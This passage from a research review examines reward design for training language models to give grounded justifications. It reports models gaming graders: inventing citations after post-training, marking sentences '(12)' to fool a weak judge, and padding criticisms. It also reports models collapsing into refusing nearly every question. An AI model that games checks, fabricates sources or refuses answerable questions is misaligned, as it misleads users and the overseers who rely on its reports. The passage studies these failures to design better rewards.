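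The all-or-nothing reward made answers shorter, mostly by removing errors. Biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This result depended on the penalty for drifting from the original model. When the researchers set that penalty too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that contained nothing to contradict.

The test for contradictions also misses unsupported claims that no document contradicts. The false count of 35 ballots would fail if the search found the union's records, but no document is likely to state that an invented notice doesn't exist. The confident Ellery justification would probably get full marks, since nothing on file contradicts a remark about leverage. A reward for supported claims gives that justification 0 because its analysis is unsupported.

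### Credit for declining to answer

The no-contradiction reward gives "I don't know" a score of 1, the same as a correct answer. Attempting an answer can never score higher than declining, so only the drift penalty keeps the model answering.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer when p is above one half. A binary reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer penalizes declining as much as being wrong, so the model loses nothing by guessing.

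Before training with either reward, a Llama 3.1 model was right on 37.7% of questions and wrong on 54.1%, across four sets of questions with retrieved documents. The two-valued reward raised right answers to 52.2% but lowered wrong ones only to 47.7%, so the model almost never declined to answer. With the three-valued reward, it was right on 44.4% and wrong on 18.8%. That is about 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than with the two-valued reward, and 29 fewer wrong ones. Whether this is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

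Small changes to the rewards can have large effects. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reran, gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong one, which moves the break-even point to two thirds. Several of the reruns collapsed into refusing almost everything. On 500 hard trivia questions, KnowRL's published model went from nine right answers to two, as refusals rose from 10% to 93%. Its accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, because that figure leaves out refusals.

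A model writing a justification needs an option between making a specific claim and refusing to make one. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) examines replacing an uncertain claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. For example, "The union has seldom struck after a ballot" is safer than a half-remembered count of strikes and is still informative. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for declining unanswerable questions and gives extra credit for a useful clarification. Both ideas make declining more informative, but a grader still has to decide when a claim is too vague to be useful.

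### Citations that point to nothing

Rewarding citations may improve grounding, because a reader can check a cited claim more easily than an uncited one. But a grader who only counts citations will also reward invented ones.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 points between the two effects. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of the citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time because that output contained more citations.

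This fits the idea that training rewards the look of scholarship, but doesn't prove it. Models that have learned to follow instructions might invent sources because someone asked for them. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting, and it did not. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

Newer citation rewards depend on more than the number of citations. *DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training models to write research reports, has a judge rate how well the cited passages support each claim (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether they are relevant to it. A separate format term measures the share of citations that lead to a passage the model retrieved. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), support counts for 0.6 of the citation reward and format for 0.4. If its format term works like the one in *DR Tulu*, a report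 whose citations all lead to retrieved passages that support none of its claims still earns 0.4. The same report without citations would earn 0 if its claims needed them, so adding citations that support nothing would raise the reward.

The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* are also lenient. They count a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the passage, and as partly supported even if a small portion contradicts the passage. The sentence "The union has held 35 strike ballots since 2004, and 2 led to a strike within three months" differs from the real records by one number. That error lowers the base rate from 10% to under 6%, but the sentence could easily earn at least half marks.

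*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a requirement to deal with irrelevant citations. The model must support each intermediate fact with a correct citation and link those facts in a chain to its final answer. Thirty cited facts about the harbour would earn no reward, because none of them leads to a conclusion about the strike.

### What a complete answer should contain

A checker that marks only what a response says does not detect what it leaves out. Rubrics address this by listing the points a good answer should cover. Earlier rubrics for the Ellery forecast gave credit for stating a base rate whether or not it was true, so the obvious next step is to check both that a response covers the listed points and that evidence supports what it says about them.

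Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared the two separately and together. Their grounding mark G is 1 only if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted. The coverage score C gives most of its credit for required points and the rest for optional ones. The combined reward is

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,W$$

where W is again a win over an answer from the original model. These are results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures average four factual benchmarks, and the last is the win rate against a fixed model on creative writing.

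| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage score | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Each reward improved its own target and made the other's worse, and a second model showed the same pattern. The combined reward beat the untrained model on every measure, but it kept less than a third of the gain in grounding. The model that was worst at staying within its evidence produced the most preferred creative writing. Going beyond the evidence is not a fault in fiction, but a developer who tracked only preferences would have picked that model.

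Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, observed that rubrics mostly reward the presence of things. In one large training set, about 90% of criteria call for something to be in the response and under 9% for something to be absent. Their reward, FORK, therefore scores each sentence as well as each criterion. Every criterion has one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. A sentence counts only if it collects enough credit and a model judges it factually correct. The share of sentences that pass is the precision P, and FORK combines it with rubric coverage C:

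$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

With β = 1, a response that covers 90% of the rubric but has only 20% precision scores 0.33, while an ordinary rubric reward would give it 0.90. Repeating a point doesn't raise the score, because the copies split the same credit.

On medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, answers from a model trained on coverage alone beat the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time. Answers from a model trained with FORK beat them 68.0% of the time, with similar coverage and much less text. But FORK's grader assesses correctness without retrieving any sources. That may be adequate for textbook medicine, where a model has learned a good deal, but it would not help with the ballots at Ellery.

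### Analysis that no source can confirm

Most useful justifications draw conclusions that their sources don't state. For example, a writer may need to infer that a strike before 1 July is less likely because talks are scheduled until 15 July. A claim checker could simply mark that sentence unsupported, but this teaches the model to stop drawing conclusions. Exempting the sentence instead lets the model avoid the check by presenting doubtful claims as analysis. The judge in *From Refuse to Richness* can make either mistake, because its instructions include a label for sentences that need no factual support and also tell it to be strict with factual ones.

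A grader could score facts and inferences separately. For the fact score, the grader would check the ballot count and the notice against their sources. For the inference score, the grader would take those facts as given and judge whether the conclusion follows, accepting that 2 strikes in 20 ballots suggest about a 10% chance of a strike and rejecting "undoubtedly no strike" on the same record. The false version, whose facts are wrong but whose reasoning is sound, would then get a low fact score and a good inference score.

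Existing methods only partly reward claims that evidence supports. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of a model's reasoning steps to the reward for a right answer. This still scores facts rather than inferences, because a step can be true without supporting the next one. The chains in *Chaining the Evidence* connect facts to an answer, but the method trains on questions with known answers. A separate score for inferences in open-ended justifications is still only a proposal, and confident wording could sway the judge who assigns it, as it did the judges in earlier experiments.

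A second model with access to the sources could act as a critic, finding the weakest step in a justification by looking for specific faults, such as "the records show 20 ballots, not 35". Confirming one objection takes less work than auditing a whole text. But critics can exploit rewards too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for the share of human criticisms it reproduced and learned to produce far too many criticisms. When the reward also counted precision, the model eventually repeated identical criticisms, and the researchers had to instruct the grader to look for repetition. A critic of justifications would need to lose reward for objections that the sources don't support.

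Debate goes further by having one model defend the justification and another attack it, while a judge who can open the sources decides. For analysis, the attacker could bring counterevidence that the defender left out, such as a port where a union struck in the middle of talks. None of the training experiments above used debate as a reward, so its value for this purpose is untested. In the persuasion studies, people responded to the number of claims and hardly noticed false ones, so a judge who doesn't open the sources might favour whichever side makes more claims.

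### Asking the model to report on itself

The model that wrote a justification sometimes has the best information about which parts it made up. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes training a model to write a "confession" after its answer, listing what a good answer should have done and whether the answer did it. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

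The confession judge can also be fooled, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should still earn more reward because it is easier. If a task is so hard that an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time, the trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but an honest admission that points to the trick is easy to verify, and it earns more reward than the lie as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

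They tested this with a deliberately weak judge and requests that set the number of words in each sentence. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge got worse at detecting failures in the answers. Yet the model's confessions, scored by the same weak judge, became more accurate during training, and eventually the model nearly always admitted the failures.

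Unsupported reasoning is harder to check than a word count. Barak and colleagues also report that models confess less reliably when a failure comes from real confusion than when it is intentional. A model might admit that it invented a notice to fill a gap, but if it misremembers the ballot count as 35, it has no known error to report. Self-reports are therefore better suited to fabrication than to honest mistakes or weak analysis. It is not yet known whether they would work on the inferences in a justification, and the researchers note that a model may not confess to faults nobody asked about.

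### Programs that recognise the look of evidence

If checking sources is too expensive, a developer might only detect whether the text appears to contain evidence. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models turn rubric criteria such as cogency into Python programs. The programs check features of the wording and structure, and run without a model judge. The figures below show how often each method picked the preferred response of a pair. The programs' figures are the best result among nine versions, so they somewhat overstate the programs' accuracy.

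| Method | Argument quality | General helpfulness | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program | 91% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 judge with written rubric | 76% | 62% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | 90% | 79% | 64% |

A program that checks no facts agreed with the preference labels on argument quality as often as GPT-5.5 did. This gives at least as much reason to doubt that the labels measure grounding as to believe that programs can measure good argument, since features visible in the text were enough to reproduce most of the labels. On health questions, where the preferred answers came from physicians, the best program did little better than chance.

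Detecting the wording of evidence only measures whether a justification appears to contain evidence. A program that gives points for figures and dates would score "20 ballots" and "35 ballots" the same, even if only one figure is correct. It could still be useful for quickly finding justifications with no evidence. The fastest set of programs ran, on average, 192 times as fast as the Qwen3 judge. But such a program would be easy to exploit as a training reward, because a model could learn to produce the features the program counts. Dhole and colleagues warn of this and leave the question of training to future work.

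### Forecasting patterns as a reward

The sixty patterns from the forecasting tournament are better justified as a reward than surface features, because researchers checked the patterns against real outcomes. Karvetski and colleagues propose using them to screen judgments that come with one written rationale and no track record, but did not train a model on them.

The pattern score works fairly well for screening, which only requires identifying bad rationales. If it were used as a reward, the model would also be rewarded for raising the scores of rationales that were already acceptable. In that range, higher pattern scores no longer went with better forecasts, so the model would be rewarded for changes that had no known connection with accuracy.

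Many of the patterns are also easy to fake. A model can avoid the penalty for extreme confidence by deleting "undoubtedly", without looking up any ballots, and it can mention a comparison class without counting the cases in it. Tournament participants whom the organisers judged by a checklist wrote more but forecast no better. Training would apply such a reward to a model many thousands of times, so the patterns would probably lose validity faster.

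A more cautious design would use the patterns only to reject the worst rationales, then reward the rest for accurate probabilities and supported claims. Another would keep the patterns out of training so that developers could use them to monitor the trained model. Both are untested. The basic experiment would be to train two copies of a model on forecasting questions, one with a Brier reward alone and one with an added bonus for the patterns. Researchers could then compare the two models' probabilities on later questions and the share of their cited facts that are real.
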